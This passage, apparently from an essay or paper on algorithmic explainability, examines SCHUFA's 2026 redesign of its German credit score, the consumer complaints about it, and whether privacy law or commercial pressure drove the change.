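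On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA replaced the basic score with a new one that it publishes in full. According to SCHUFA, the score runs from 100 to 999 points, and a person can calculate it herself by adding up her points for twelve criteria. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, gives the points for payment problems. Someone with none on record gets 264 points. Someone who has settled a problem gets 100 at first, 135 after a year and 152 after two. If a problem is still unresolved, SCHUFA doesn't calculate a score.

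Andre Muhle, the head of SCHUFA's decision-making strategies department, explained to journalists how SCHUFA had got there:

- It removed interactions between criteria as far as possible. Under the old system, taking out a credit card could affect the score through six different factors, including the number of cards, the age of the oldest one and the number of current accounts. The new design allowed two or three at most.
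- It preferred criteria whose risk moves in one direction. Almost 90% of consumers had taken out no loan in the past year, for example, and each additional loan raises the risk. These are the monotonic constraints of the American lenders, this time as a way to make the score easier for consumers to follow.
- It dropped some criteria that predicted well but were hard to explain.

SCHUFA kept logistic regression for its new score. Birkholz ruled out complex AI models because they would bring a further "loss of explainability", which is the consideration Goodman and Flaxman wanted developers to apply when choosing an algorithm. But the old score also used logistic regression, and nobody outside SCHUFA could understand it. The new score is easier to understand mainly because SCHUFA used fewer criteria, let them interact less, and published the points.

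In the redesign, SCHUFA gave up a gain in accuracy. Muhle said that newer data alone would have made the score clearly better at telling good risks from bad. Dropping the criteria that were hard to explain cancelled out that improvement, so SCHUFA expected the new score to be about as accurate as the old one. No lender noticed a loss. Huertas reports that, according to SCHUFA, tests by its corporate customers confirmed the score's predictive quality. SCHUFA also says that 83% of consumers stayed in the same score class, while 9% moved up and 8% moved down.

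Few lenders use the new score so far. When SCHUFA described the changeover, about 25% of the companies that had used its industry scores had switched, including only eight of its 100 largest customers. It expected about 50% of all customers and 25 of the largest 100 to have switched by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch, and the old scores remain available until the end of 2028. A refused applicant can log in and add up the twelve numbers that make up her new score, but if her bank relied on an old industry score, the new one doesn't explain the procedure "actually applied" to her.

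### What consumers did with a readable score

The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, collected complaints that reached its advice centres between March and May 2026. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) reports them as individual cases and states that they can't show how common the problems are. Some people complained that their score had fallen although their finances hadn't changed, and that SCHUFA answered their questions with general information. One man with no debts and more than 300,000 euros available scored 695. Another found that SCHUFA had recorded the wrong length of time at his address. SCHUFA said it would correct the error only if he paid for an official certificate of residence.

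Nobody could have made many of the other complaints under the old score. People understood the new rules but objected to losing points for switching to a cheaper bank account, moving house, or never having wanted a credit card. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" one asked. Blasek similarly asks why three new accounts or cards should earn 82 points if opened within 28 days and none if spread over three months. She suggests that if SCHUFA can only point to its statistics in reply, consumers have gone from one black box into the next.

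That seems too harsh. A 22-year-old who can see that the score counts against people with short histories can complain to a regulator, a newspaper or his member of parliament, whereas OQ, the woman in the SCHUFA judgment, couldn't learn which facts had counted. But the complaints support Górski's point that people want a justification as well as an explanation. They also lend some support to the worry about gaming. Some consumers told the advice centres that they felt forced to choose contracts with the score in mind, and keeping an unwanted credit card for 15 years to earn points doesn't make someone a better credit risk.

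### Did the law do it?

SCHUFA's public explanation for its new score says that consumers now take out more small loans and use comparison websites, and that people in a digital society want transparency and control over their data. It does not mention the Court of Justice. In a separate answer, SCHUFA says that simplifying its scores and criteria made the transparency possible. This supports half of the claim that privacy law makes interpretability a design requirement, because SCHUFA had to build a simpler score to explain it to everyone. SCHUFA does not say that a legal duty was its reason for explaining the score.

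Huertas reports that SCHUFA calls its reforms voluntary, while commentators consider them "effectively unavoidable" after the Court's rulings. According to Blasek, SCHUFA dates its transparency campaign to 2022, a year before the Court ruled against it, and traces the idea to a 2018 report by a government advisory council on consumer affairs. Birkholz, then its new chief executive, wanted a more open company. But a German court had already referred OQ's case to Luxembourg in 2021, so SCHUFA knew when it started the campaign that it might lose. In February 2024, while the redesign was under way, the German cabinet approved a bill to make credit scoring more transparent, and the Lobbyregister's entry of June 2024 shows that SCHUFA was lobbying on it.

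The rulings required an explanation of the score, and SCHUFA could have tried to provide one by attaching counterfactuals to its 250 criteria. It went further than the law demanded, probably partly to protect its reputation, since it holds data on about 68 million people and most of them dislike being scored in secret. Commercial reasons also played a part. SCHUFA says it cut the weight of credit enquiries from 40% to about 20% because people now shop around online, and it would have needed to update a model built on data from 2014 in any case.

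Studying SCHUFA alone cannot separate these causes, because no comparable company went through the same years without the GDPR. The American record has the same weakness, since the duty to give reasons covers all lenders. The best available test is to compare companies under the same law but different commercial pressure, or under different laws but similar pressure. Germany may soon provide such a comparison. Section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act, which vzbv describes as the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring, applies from November 2026. It also covers SCHUFA's competitors, and Huertas advises banks to look carefully at credit agencies that have made no comparable reforms. Most Germans have never heard of those agencies, so the agencies have less of a reputation to protect. If they also use fewer criteria and publish their points over the next few years, the law will be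 a much more convincing explanation than it is for SCHUFA.
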